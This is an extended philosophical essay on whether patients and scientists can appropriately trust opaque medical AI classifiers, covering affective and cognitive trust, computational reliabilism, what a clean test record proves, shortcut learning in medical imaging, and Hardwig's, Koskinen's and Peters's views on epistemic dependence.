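If Ryan or Al is right, access to the evidence would not justify affective trust in the classifier. Someone who traced every multiplication from the scan to "meningioma, 94 per cent" would find no hidden concern for the patient. The argument against opaque algorithms would then be correct that affective trust in them is inappropriate, but opacity would not be the reason, because such trust would be just as inappropriate in a ten-line program that the patient understood completely.

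Nickel offers an objection to the responsiveness argument, using the example of a professor called Zorn, who writes long comments on her students' essays although everybody knows that almost none of them read the comments. Sam, a student who has never spoken to her, believes that professors should write comments, expects her to do it, and would resent getting an essay back without any. He seems to trust her, yet he can't suppose that she writes them because he is counting on her. If trusting people does not require them to respond to our reliance on them, a machine's inability to respond in this way is not enough to rule out trusting it. But Sam's resentment would make sense because Zorn had neglected her duties to her students, so the example applies to the classifier only if a machine can have obligations.

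The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp think an AI system can be trustworthy without goodwill. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their view, a system's obligations derive from two sorts of function, one based on what its designers intended and the other on its history of successful performance. A system with strong dispositions to fulfil both is maximally trustworthy. Goodwill can make something more trustworthy, but it is never required. On this view, the patient would want evidence that the classifier fulfils its functions, which would be evidence of its reliability.

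Ryan and Al both confine their claims to narrow AI. A more general system such as Neuro-VL, which answers questions in ordinary language, might reply differently to a patient who writes that she is depending on it. That would be a response of a sort, so Al's argument is harder to apply to Neuro-VL than to the bare classifier. Ryan could still say that a different reply doesn't show that the patient matters to the system.

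### Whether to extend the concept

Viehoff thinks that what the word "trust" covers is partly a matter of choice, and asks which concept it would be best to have. One alternative to accounts like those of Jones and Hawley comes from C. Thi Nguyen, who holds that to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through, as a climber may trust a rope. Trust still differs from mere reliance on this account, because a climber can rely on a rope while constantly checking it. The account also implies that the patient can literally trust the classifier, and that Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear. Viehoff concludes that neither sort of account is clearly better so long as everyone knows which one they are using.

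People may mix them up in practice. Ryan worries that talk of trusting AI will mislead users about what it can do and obscure the responsibility of the companies behind it. Viehoff replies that if nobody can trust a system, nobody can distrust it either, so the patient could only decline to rely on the classifier. Yet it may be useful for her to be suspicious of it and angry about it, especially if a large company with other aims has more or less forced it on her. He is inclined to think this benefit currently outweighs the risk of misplaced trust, though he grants the question is partly empirical. In *The Conditions of Trust*, Pope (2024) also holds that people can trust AI, and thinks the pressing question is whether they should.

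Viehoff's argument is about how useful an attitude is, and he says explicitly that an attitude may be useful even if it does not fit its object. The argument therefore gives the patient no reason to believe that the classifier wishes her well. Affective trust in the classifier would remain inappropriate even if everyone used the word more broadly. If the patient needs someone to be angry with, she could direct her anger at the company.

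### Trusting the people behind the system

Many who reject trust in AI think that trust belongs with the people responsible for the AI. Ryan says that eBay users rely on the website and its algorithms but trust the company, or the people who work there, to protect them from fraud. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Viehoff argues from blame that if someone's phone fails and she feels betrayed by the engineer who designed it, she had trusted the engineer and not the phone.

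This gives the patient somebody whose motives she can ask about. The hospital may have bought the classifier because it found tumours that doctors had missed, or because it was cheaper than another neuroradiologist. The developer may or may not have told hospitals about the scans on which it failed. She would look for the answers in purchasing records, published tests and the company's past conduct. She would find very little in the classifier's weights. There could be exceptions, as with the doctor whom the clinic paid for each operation. If the developer also sold follow-up scans and had set the program to report a tumour on slight evidence, that setting would reveal something about its motives. But an auditor could find the setting and tell her about it without giving her full access.

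Von Eschenbach makes transparency a condition of trust, but he ends up close to this position. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, he argues that methods for opening the black box have so far done little to make these systems clearer to most observers. He thinks it more fruitful to make the wider system of people, institutions and technology around AI more trustworthy.

The patient may not be able to have affective trust in the developers, because they have never heard of her and so cannot be moved by the thought that she in particular is counting on them. They may still care about patients in general, and the case of Professor Zorn suggests that this could be enough for affective trust. Ryan reports that philosophers also disagree about whether people can trust an organisation itself, such as a company or hospital, or only its members. He insists that companies remain responsible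 for what their systems do, even when the systems act in ways that nobody designed.

Even if the patient has excellent evidence of the developers' goodwill, she has little reason to believe the classifier's label. The developers may want to help her but have trained the classifier on images from a different type of scanner, so that it often mislabels scans like hers.

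## Cognitive trust and evidence of reliability

To believe the label, the patient needs evidence that the classifier usually gets scans like hers right. Trust based on such evidence is called cognitive trust. The concept comes from research on trust between people. In *Trust as a Social Reality* (1985), the sociologists J. David Lewis and Andrew Weigert described everyday trust as a mixture of feeling and rational thought. On the rational side, people choose whom to trust, in which matters and under what circumstances, based on what they take to be good reasons.

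Ten years later, the management researcher Daniel McAllister measured cognitive and affective trust separately in a study of 194 managers and professionals. His questions about cognitive trust included whether a colleague was dedicated to the job and had a track record that left no reason to doubt their competence. Those about affective trust included whether the two could talk freely about difficulties at work. McAllister was measuring how much people trusted their colleagues, not whether that trust was justified. But his questions show what kind of evidence cognitive trust requires, and it doesn't include being able to follow a colleague's reasoning. A manager who can't read a balance sheet may still have excellent grounds for cognitive trust in the firm's accountant.

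Premise 1 of the argument against opaque algorithms therefore seems false for cognitive trust. The patient could know that the classifier is right about 97 scans in every 100 without having any of the evidence behind her own label. Defenders of the premise would have to show that nobody can get good enough evidence of reliability without also looking at how the algorithm produces its outputs.

### Computational reliabilism

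The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán thinks people can get evidence of reliability. He and Nico Formanek defended *computational reliabilism* in 2018 as an account of when scientists may believe the results of computer simulations. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma 2021) applied the account to medical AI, and *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends it to machine learning in general. Computational reliabilism adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds, roughly, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there even if she knows nothing about retinas.

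Durán describes two ways a person might be justified in believing an algorithm's output. The first is transparency: someone must show her, directly or indirectly, the path the algorithm took to the output, and she needs reasons to think it took that path. The second is computational reliabilism, on which she is justified if and only if the output came from a reliable system, one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To make a system reliable, people have to specify, code, implement and maintain it in keeping with a range of *reliability indicators*.

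One of his examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. A research team used it to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and it picked out baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. The team could also draw a graph of how the drug acts, including its effect on AAK1, which helps the virus enter cells. An advocate of transparency would appeal to that graph or to the operations that led to the result, while a computational reliabilist would appeal to the methods, metrics and expertise that went into making and using the system.

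Durán divides the indicators into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, computer-based scientific practice, and the social construction of reliability. For the scan classifier, technical performance might include its error rate on scans outside its training data. Scientific practice might include whether the classifier's categories match those that pathologists use. The social indicators might include whether specialists who did not help build it have tried it, criticised it and come to accept it.

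Durán argues that a high score is not enough to justify trust in an algorithm, using the example of a program that labelled people as criminals from their faces. Its developers, Wu and Zhang, used more than 1,850 ID photos, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions. Their figure of 95 per cent was an AUC, the chance that a program ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which would be 50 per cent by guessing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as a sign that it had not simply memorised the photos the first time.

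Durán still counts the program as unreliable. He points out that developers can reach a high score by choosing data and settings carefully, and that Ptolemy's model of the planets made accurate predictions although it was wrong about how they move. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, explains the verdict in terms of expert knowledge. Experts do not regard facial structure as a reliable sign of criminality, so the program is unreliable under computational reliabilism however well it scores. But to apply this indicator, somebody has to know that the program works from faces, which is obvious when it receives nothing else. The classifier receives a whole brain scan and could be using any part of it, so the experts might not know what to object to.

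Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot supply the reasons it is meant to provide. Suppose an algorithm classifies skin cancers, and a second program shows a doctor that the algorithm relied on the size, shape and colour of the mole. The explanation is appealing, but the second program may have ignored variables that affected the result. To rule this out, the doctor would have to make that program transparent too, and the same doubt would arise about whatever she used to do so. This shows that an explanation needs its own support, but reliabilists have little reason to conclude that the doctor can't get it, because researchers could test the second program in much the same way as they tested the first.

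Durán and Jongsma's article is not entirely clear about how transparency relates to reliability. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point to a passage that calls transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing the reliability of black-box algorithms. If Durán and Jongsma meant that, their position is much closer to their opponents' than the rest of the article suggests.

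Reliabilism, at least in its simple form, makes justification depend on whether the process that produced a belief is reliable, not on what the believer knows about that process. The philosopher Laurence BonJour objected in 1980 with the case of Norman, who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. Norman's clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational, even though it is true and comes from a reliable process.

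The patient would be in Norman's position if she believed the classifier on a whim and it happened to be excellent. Appropriate trust is trust that she has good reason to hold, so she needs some evidence that the classifier is reliable, such as test results or the word of someone who has seen them and whom she has reason to believe. She does not need the evidence behind her own label. Evidence of reliability gives her a reason to believe the label, but not yet a reason to have surgery. Durán and Jongsma also accept this limit, and say that doctors still have to deliberate about what to do with a reliable result.

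### Which kinds of trust call for an explanation

Baron reaches a similar conclusion by comparing theories of trust. His paper sorts seven notions of trust into strong and moderate ones, which he discusses in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of ABC's Philosopher's Zone. The strong notions require goodwill or a moral commitment from the trustee. Baron finds it plausible that they also require explanation, since the trustor has to understand the trustee's motives. But he thinks current AI systems have no minds, which makes strong trust in them a mistake.

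Moderate notions of trust require reliance plus something less demanding than stronger notions do. One example is *discretionary authority*, which a person gives a system by letting it make decisions she would otherwise make herself, as she might give a lawyer power of attorney. She believes both that the system will work and that it ought to, as she would with a car under warranty. If it fails, she can hold the manufacturer to account.

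Baron also counts as moderate a notion of trust that Nguyen proposes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* alongside the more familiar ones. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through. Nguyen describes this trust as a general disposition not to question, which comes in degrees and can survive a moment of doubt. He thinks that limited beings often have to adopt it to cope with the world at all. He also uses it to explain why people feel betrayed when a rope or their own memory fails them, since they had made it part of how they think and act.

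Nguyen mentions climbers who have to decide whether to trust an old rope. They need to know whether it will still hold after the use and abuse it has had, whatever its manufacturer intended. A sensible climber would examine the rope before setting off and then stop thinking about it on the rock face. The patient could likewise stop questioning the classifier if she had good reason to think that the hospital had examined it and would keep doing so. She would have no such reason if the hospital had also stopped questioning it.

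Baron argues that appropriate reliance on AI does not require an explanation. Researchers can measure how often a system's diagnoses match the diseases patients turn out to have, and whether this changes between America, Australia and Europe, without knowing what happens inside it. He also thinks reliance can be appropriate when nobody is able to explain the system. He imagines someone who finds an alien object in a field and discovers that it is very good at providing recipes to suit their tastes. After using it for long enough, the finder can reasonably rely on it, although nobody could explain it even in principle.

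The recipe device is an example of reliance, so Baron needs a further step to get to trust. He holds that good evidence that something works is also a good reason to stop questioning it, and that the decision to stop is partly practical, since constant questioning gets in the way of using it. On his view, then, the kinds of trust that suit AI do not require explanation. He accepts that being able to explain a system makes it easier to rely on. He also considers whether a society might be morally healthier if it gave up some efficiency and used only complex systems that people understood. That would be a reason to choose different systems, but it would not show that anyone lacked good evidence about the present ones.

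In *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025), Ning Fan objects that opacity rules out such trust, while Robertson defends Baron. Since Baron's claim is conditional on a sound inductive basis, the dispute depends largely on how far past success can support trust when nobody knows what produced it.

A variation on the recipe device shows what may be right in Fan's objection. Suppose the owner has had ten years of excellent dinners from it, then learns that he has kidney disease and must avoid certain foods. If he knew that the device analysed his blood, he could expect the recipes to change. If he knew that it relied on what he had enjoyed in the past, he would expect them to make him ill. Because he does not know how it chooses recipes, he can infer little from those ten years about whether the next one will suit him. For someone whose health and circumstances had stayed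 the same, ten years of good dinners would still be an excellent reason to trust the next recipe. Opacity makes it hard to know when a track record no longer applies, but it does not make the device untrustworthy in every case.

The owner also has an advantage over the patient, because he learns at dinner whether each recipe was good. The patient will not learn whether her label is correct until a surgeon has taken a sample, and she has only one scan to go by, so her inductive basis has to come from other people's scans.

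### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital has tested the classifier on 1,000 scans with known diagnoses and it labelled every one correctly. It may still make mistakes. If it has a probability *p* of being wrong about any given scan, and the cases are independent, the chance of 1,000 correct labels in a row is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. If the true error rate were higher than that, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of happening. Statisticians call this rate of about 3 in 1,000 the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate. After *n* cases without an error, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

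Error rates below the bound could easily produce the same record. A classifier that was wrong about one scan in 1,000 would still have a 37 per cent chance of making no mistakes on the test. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 correct labels in a row.

The calculation also depends on how the hospital collected the cases. If the 1,000 images came from only 100 patients, and the classifier tends to get a patient's images either all right or all wrong, the images amount to about 100 independent cases and the bound rises to about 3 per cent. Reporting only the best of many attempts is also misleading. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions, each with an error rate of 0.3 per cent, on separate sets of 1,000 scans. The chance that at least one version will make no errors is about 64 per cent.

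The patient may also differ from most of the people in the test. Suppose she has had brain surgery, which changes how a scan looks. Only 20 of the 1,000 patients in the test had also had it. The classifier was right about all 20, but on those cases alone the upper bound on its error rate is about 14 per cent. The bound of 3 in 1,000 was for the whole group, and the classifier could meet it while often being wrong about people like her.

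The record may also be for something other than what the patient is relying on. If the neuroradiologist looks at the classifier's label before he writes his report, she needs to know how often he is right when he uses the classifier. Buijsman describes experiments in which people did not get the full benefit of an accurate system. In one, participants had to tell deceptive hotel reviews from genuine ones with help from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. They were right in 53.9 per cent of cases, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without help, because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those helped by a system with 85 per cent accuracy did worse and put in less effort than those whose system had 75 per cent accuracy.

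Véliz and colleagues raise the recruiters' problem for medicine, calling it *automation complacency*, and wonder whether transparency would give some protection against it. Either way, the hospital could test how well its doctors do with the classifier. The problem calls for different evidence of reliability, which the patient could have without seeing how either the doctor or the classifier reached a conclusion.

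### Records that conceal a shortcut

The calculation's most serious limit is that it applies only to cases from the population that the hospital tested. Suppose the hospital scans everyone with a suspected tumour on one machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image, and everyone else on another, which doesn't. Suppose also that every tumour was suspected and every suspicion was correct, so the mark appears on all the scans of patients with tumours and on no others. A classifier trained on these images could learn to detect the mark and ignore the brain. It would then label another 1,000 scans from the same hospital without a mistake, and 3 in 1,000 would be a valid upper bound on its error rate there.

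Another hospital that buys the classifier has the same two machines but sends patients to whichever is free, so half of its scans carry the mark whether or not there is a tumour. Of its next 1,000 patients, 100 have tumours. The classifier finds 50 of these, but it also reports tumours in 450 of the 900 patients who have none. Only 50 of its 500 reports of a tumour are correct, so a patient with such a report has a one in ten chance of having a tumour, the same as before the scan.

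Computer scientists call this kind of dependence a *shortcut*. Wu and Zhang tested their face-reading program by assigning the labels at random, but that test would not have caught a shortcut. Random labels do not correlate with the mark, so accuracy falls to chance, just as it would for a classifier that had learned to recognise tumours.

John Zech and colleagues found a real case of this kind in 2018, when they trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could also identify which of these two institutions an X-ray came from, using only the image, more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This was possible partly because of the metal markers that technicians place at the edge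 of the picture to show left and right.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Zech's group calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every National Institutes of Health image, without looking for pneumonia, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images. So a large part of the network's higher score could have come from recognising the hospital. The network had presumably learned something about pneumonia as well, because it did not drop to chance on the Indiana images, as the imaginary classifier did.

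Shortcuts can draw on features no doctor would think to check. In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The networks did better than chance, with AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Nothing in a knee reveals what someone eats or drinks, so the networks presumably used traces of other things, such as where the X-ray was taken or who the patient was.

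A misleading pattern can also be true of the patients. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers were training models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

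Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. In the data, however, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked well. More records from the same hospitals would only have confirmed this pattern. But if a hospital had relied on it to send these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive, and the records would no longer have predicted their risk accurately.

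The researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. Nobody had found the asthma rule in them, but they had learned from the same data and might have picked up that rule and others nobody knew about. In their 2015 paper, Caruana's group trained a more readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It was about as accurate as less readable models, and doctors could see how much each factor raised or lowered the predicted risk. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but doctors could find and correct it.

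Véliz and colleagues give an example of how an algorithm's record of reliability can go out of date. They imagine a reliable algorithm that judges how severe patients' cancers are. One postcode has a toxic factory in it, so when an MRI scan from there is unclear, the algorithm rightly favours a diagnosis of serious cancer. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still favours that diagnosis. Some patients now have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. The mistake is hard to notice because a patient who has had a harmless tumour removed looks just like one whom surgery has saved. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised controlled trials would reveal it, not the indicators of computational reliabilism.

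A reliabilist can answer that a good trial is also evidence of reliability, and that Durán's definition already requires people to maintain a system as well as build it. This seems fair, but it means that hospitals have to keep establishing a system's reliability. Véliz and colleagues contrast algorithms with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for many years before they understood it. Aspirin keeps working the same way, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. The factory example shows that even an algorithm that never changes can become unreliable when the world around it changes.

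### What partial access adds

In the case of the scanner mark, an accurate map of which parts of the image most affected the label would highlight the corner. An engineer could then cover the corner and see whether the label changed, or paste the mark onto a scan of a healthy brain. If the classifier labelled that scan "meningioma", she would know that its record at the original hospital was no reason to trust it anywhere else, even if she did not know what any of the weights did.

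She could run both tests without access to the inner workings if she thought of the corner, but a scan has too many features for anyone to test them all. A map, or a readable model trained on the same data, can help identify which features to test and what to watch for later. For example, a hospital that knew the algorithm was using postcodes would have a reason to test it again when the factory closed.

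A trial at the new hospital would also have shown that the classifier failed there, though not why. According to Buijsman, Maya Krishnan argues that people can identify bias by comparing a system's results for different groups, without being able to explain the system. This only works for groups that someone has thought to compare, so it has the same weakness as covering parts of the scan. A map that shows nothing odd is only modest evidence that the classifier is sound, since the map may have missed something or highlighted the right part of the brain for the wrong reason.

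Partial access can therefore give someone good reason to withdraw cognitive trust that an excellent record seemed to support. This is a reason to look inside a system where possible, especially if the patients or machines differ from those in the tests. But the engineer needed only one fact about the classifier to see the problem, and she could have told the patient. The patient may also have good reason to trust a classifier that nobody can explain, if the hospital has tested it on its own machines, with enough patients like her, and keeps checking the results against what surgeons find.

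## Epistemic trust and the need for someone to answer for a claim

The patient can learn from test results how often the classifier is right. If she then believes its label, she places epistemic trust in the classifier. Some philosophers think that depending on an unchecked conclusion is acceptable only if a person can answer for it. They developed this view by thinking about scientists, who depend on one another's conclusions all the time.

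### A result with 99 authors

Ninety-nine physicists published a three-and-a-half-page paper in 1983 on charmed particles, short-lived particles they had produced at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes their work, based on an account from one of them, William Bugg. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team split into five groups to examine more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 events that seemed interesting, and found charmed particles in 47 of them. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on its third of the data.

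Nobody could have done this experiment alone. Bugg expected a better technique within three years, so the result would have been out of date long before one person could finish. According to Hardwig, many coauthors of such a paper will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

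Hardwig offers two answers to the question of who knows what the paper reports, and leaves readers to choose. Either individual physicists know it "vicariously", without having all the evidence, or only the team knows it, and each member should say "we know" instead of "I know". He finds it unattractive to say that such research never produces knowledge. The second answer preserves the traditional idea that whoever knows something has the evidence for it. But it leaves the question about trust open, because each physicist will still believe the result, and may base her next experiment on it, while other people hold most of the evidence.

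Hardwig thinks that if one person has good evidence for a claim, and a second person has good reason to think the first person has it, the second may rationally believe the claim too, even if she hasn't done the research, couldn't do it, can't assess it and perhaps doesn't understand it. Otherwise, he argues, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be. In a 1991 paper, which Koskinen quotes, he called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

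Hardwig also holds that a chain of people who believe something on one another's word has to end with someone who has the evidence. The chain ends with the people who looked at the pictures in the physics case, and with the neuroradiologist in the patient's case. If the hospital acted on the classifier's label without any doctor looking at the scan, the chain would end with developers who have evidence that the classifier is usually right but have never seen her scan, and it isn't obvious whether their evidence is enough.

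### Believing what one is told

Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what people tell one another, disagree about what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. Suppose a stranger at a station tells a passenger that the Leeds train leaves from platform 4. *Reductionists* hold that she needs positive reasons to think him reliable, such as his railway uniform (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*). *Non-reductionists* hold that she may believe him by default if she has no good reason to doubt him. There are also hybrid views.

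One argument for trusting speakers by default is that hearers usually cannot independently confirm that a speaker is trustworthy, so they could learn very little from others if such confirmation were required. Fricker (1994) rejects this argument because she denies that confirmation is generally impossible. The two sides disagree about how much a hearer must know about the speaker, but neither requires the hearer to see the speaker's evidence.

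The same goes for the patient. Reductionists would ask her for some reason to think the neuroradiologist reliable, and non-reductionists might not ask even for that. Hardwig points out that on her own she might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but to confirm that a doctor is competent she would generally have to know what doctors know. If she asks other doctors, she depends on them as well. She may also refuse to believe the neuroradiologist if she learns that he is lying or stands to gain from the diagnosis. Hardwig thinks such objections matter more when they come from laypeople than from colleagues, because colleagues can test an expert's arguments for themselves.

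It is less clear whether anyone may believe a program by default, because the passenger presumes that the stranger is trying to tell her the truth, and the classifier has no such aim. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that AI systems can act enough like human experts to raise many of the same questions about testimony, including which of these "pseudoexperts" to rely on. The patient doesn't have to decide whether default belief is justified, because good test results would meet the stricter, reductionist requirement.

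Cardiff University's *Trust and the epistemic goods* observes that a patient can come to know she has a tumour by trusting her doctor's word, but that when the stakes are high people also want to understand why something is so. A doctor's bare word is a poor way to gain that understanding. A demand to see the evidence therefore makes better sense as a condition for understanding a diagnosis than for believing it. Even then, the patient could understand why a tumour gives her headaches without being able to read the scan.

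### Koskinen's argument

Even if hearers don't need the evidence behind an output, it may matter whether anyone else has it. Koskinen calls the view that grew out of Hardwig's work the *necessary trust view*. She finds it convincing but argues that it can't account for science that uses opaque AI. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Scientists have to depend on work they cannot check, and this is acceptable only if they trust the people who did it. Mere reliance is not enough.
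2. Trust of this sort is possible only towards agents who can take responsibility for what they do, and it must have rational grounds.
3. Scientists may depend on an instrument they do not understand only if someone they can trust understands it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for it.
5. So the necessary trust view cannot account for scientists' dependence on such systems.

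She adds that no other account she has examined fits both current practice and the good reasons for thinking that science needs trust. She concludes that a satisfactory theory is missing. She calls these systems highly useful and does not tell scientists to stop using them.

The first two premises rest on the ways colleagues can fail one another. A scientist has to trust that her colleagues have not faked data, worked carelessly or stolen her ideas. She also has to trust their *value-decisions*, such as whether it is worse to report an effect that isn't there or to miss one that is. Training and peer review reduce the need for trust, but somebody still has to trust the reviewers to be honest and thorough.

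Some of this does not apply to the classifier, which cannot fake a result to win a promotion. Value-decisions are a more serious problem. A program that reports tumours on slight evidence will find more of them, but will also flag more healthy people for further tests. Its developers can choose how strong the signal must be and defend their choice. But the program may also treat a faint signal differently in older patients, and because nobody decided that it should, the developers may not know that it does.

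People commonly say that those who cross a bridge trust its engineers and not the bridge, and the third premise extends this idea to instruments. Koskinen discusses the Hubble space telescope, which many people maintain. None of them understands all of it, but someone is responsible for making sure that each piece of equipment works. AI fits this account less well. Žliobaitė (2025) describes AI methods in science as learned measurement instruments and thinks they challenge the usual assumptions about responsibility. The maker of a mercury thermometer can use physics to explain why the mercury rises with temperature. A learned instrument gets the relation between input and measurement from data, and its makers may be unable to explain why that relation holds.

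The fourth premise uses Humphreys's notion of essential opacity. Koskinen accepts that no researcher is aware of every assumption behind her own work, and she doesn't demand a full understanding of scientists' minds. Scientific communities deal with this by asking researchers to document what they did, so that other experts can check it if they need to. Communities also ask for a public justification, which need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim; a chemist may get an idea from a dream so long as she can support it with experiments.

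Koskinen thinks that when a claim comes from an opaque program, there may be no independent justification to offer, only a more or less accurate account of some central features of the process. She makes an exception, which she credits to Eamon Duede, for programs that only suggest hypotheses. Even if the system that picked out baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19 had no good basis for doing so, a clinical trial could still have shown whether the drug worked.

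Koskinen also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together form a single agent who takes responsibility for the result. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow for agents that include instruments, provided the human can respond when something goes wrong. According to Koskinen, a scientist would probably notice if an image classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but might easily miss a subtler mistake. The philosopher Andy Clark requires no such monitoring, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen answers that science is stricter than everyday life about memory too. Historians question recollections before accepting them as evidence, because they know how often memory fails.

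### Answering for a system nobody can follow

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) narrows the problem by arguing that much AI used in science is transparent, including simple statistical models and decision trees, and that these often perform as well as opaque systems when researchers have organised the data into meaningful features. Where opaque systems perform better, he thinks Koskinen's argument still fails. Taking responsibility for a system could require full knowledge of how it works internally, or only the ability to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Developers of opaque systems can meet the second requirement.

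Peters gives two examples to show that the first requirement is too strong. In one, the parents of a three-year-old boy do not know everything that goes on in his brain, which is more complex than any existing AI, but they are commonly liable if he damages something.

This example shows less than Peters needs. The parents may have to pay for a neighbour's broken window, but their liability gives the neighbour no reason to believe the boy when he says that the dog did it. Similarly, a developer could promise to compensate every patient whom the classifier misdiagnosed, but a patient would learn little about her label from the promise alone. Koskinen made a similar point in her 2024 reply, which Peters quotes at length. She holds that developers are morally and sometimes legally responsible for their systems but cannot take *informed epistemic responsibility* for them.

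Peters answers that developers can also take that kind of responsibility, because they choose the training data, test the system and correct its faults. For example, they can estimate how much each feature of an image contributed to a label, remove features that should not matter, retrain the system and measure again. He worries that Koskinen's view would let developers build a system too complex for anyone to follow and then disclaim responsibility for its errors. That isn't quite what she says, since on her view they would be to blame for offering scientists a tool they could not properly vouch for.

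Peters's second example is the scientist herself. Neither she nor her colleagues know every factor that led her to a conclusion. If responsibility required full knowledge of the process, nobody could take responsibility for any scientist's conclusions, and no scientist would deserve trust. This is a serious objection to the fourth premise as it stands, because people don't meet the "fully understands" condition either.

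Koskinen can reply that she never asked scientists for full knowledge of their own minds. In the 2024 reply, she says a researcher must be able to describe, on request, the basis of the classifications she used and the criteria for individual ones. Otherwise her colleagues cannot tell whether the value-decisions in those classifications were acceptable. She says scientists can make public everything others need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. She does not think post hoc explanations of an AI system do this, because they give no reasons that justify its outputs.

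Peters asks what "everything" includes. If it includes an accurate account of all the inner processes that led to the conclusion, scientists can't provide it. If it doesn't, the opacity of an AI system no longer seems to be the problem. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. To support her diagnosis, she points out amyloid plaques (protein deposits) in a particular region. She adds that she trained on thousands of scans of Alzheimer's patients and that all her previous readings have been highly accurate. Peters thinks these are strong reasons and that an AI system could in principle provide the same sort. One method can highlight the features that mattered most to the system, and others can report its training and accuracy.

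The comparison works well for training and accuracy, which are evidence of reliability for doctors and programs alike. It works less well for the plaques, which are a reason to diagnose Alzheimer's whether or not they led the neuroradiologist to her conclusion. A highlighted patch on a scan shows at most that the program used that part of the image. It becomes a reason for the diagnosis only when somebody looks at the patch and finds plaques there.

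So Peters does not consider one answer to his question, which is that "everything that others need" can mean reasons that bear on whether the conclusion is true, without any account of the process behind it. On this reading, opacity matters only when nobody can assess the output without relying on the system that produced it. A neuroradiologist who sees a mass on the patient's scan, for example, can justify the label "meningioma" without knowing how the classifier arrived at it.

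In such cases, people have to ask whether an explanation correctly identifies what the system used. Peters lists six kinds of check, including comparing the results of several explanation methods, covering the highlighted features to see whether performance drops, and adding noise to see whether the explanation stays the same. He accepts that no single method is foolproof. Agreement among several methods is weaker evidence if they could all fail in the same way, for example because they rely on the same false assumption. Line Edslev Andersen and colleagues argued in 2021 that mathematicians have a similar reason for wanting several experts to check a proof before relying on it. According to the abstract in the Diversity Reading List's *epistemic dependence*, each further expert makes serious errors less likely because different people check proofs in different ways.

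Peters says he does not think reliability is enough. For scientists to trust developers, he would also want experts to have validated the system, scientists to have helped design it, and its explanations to be understandable and sufficiently faithful. He admits that existing methods may fall far short of these conditions. Since some uncertainty will remain, he suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees, and that research using opaque AI may deserve somewhat less trust than research without it. That seems right about confidence, but scientists also have to decide whether to publish a result or build on it, and lowering their trust helps them do that only if they know roughly how much to lower it.

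### What an answer has to contain

The physics experiment can illustrate the remaining disagreement between Koskinen and Peters. Suppose the team had used an opaque classifier to pick out charmed particles from the 300,000 measured events, and it had selected the same 47. Any physicist could look at the pictures of those 47 and judge whether the classifier was right about them. But nobody would have looked at the other events, so the team would need another reason to think the classifier had not missed many charmed particles.

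They might choose 3,000 of the rejected events at random and examine them by hand. If they found no charmed particles, they could be 95 per cent confident that the classifier had wrongly rejected no more than about one event in 1,000. But that could still mean 300 missed events, over six times the 47 it found. They would learn more by giving it 300 events that they already knew to contain charmed particles. If it picked out all of them, they could say with the same confidence that it missed no more than about 1 per cent of such events. That would be less than one missed event for the 47 it found, as long as the known events were like the ones it had to find.

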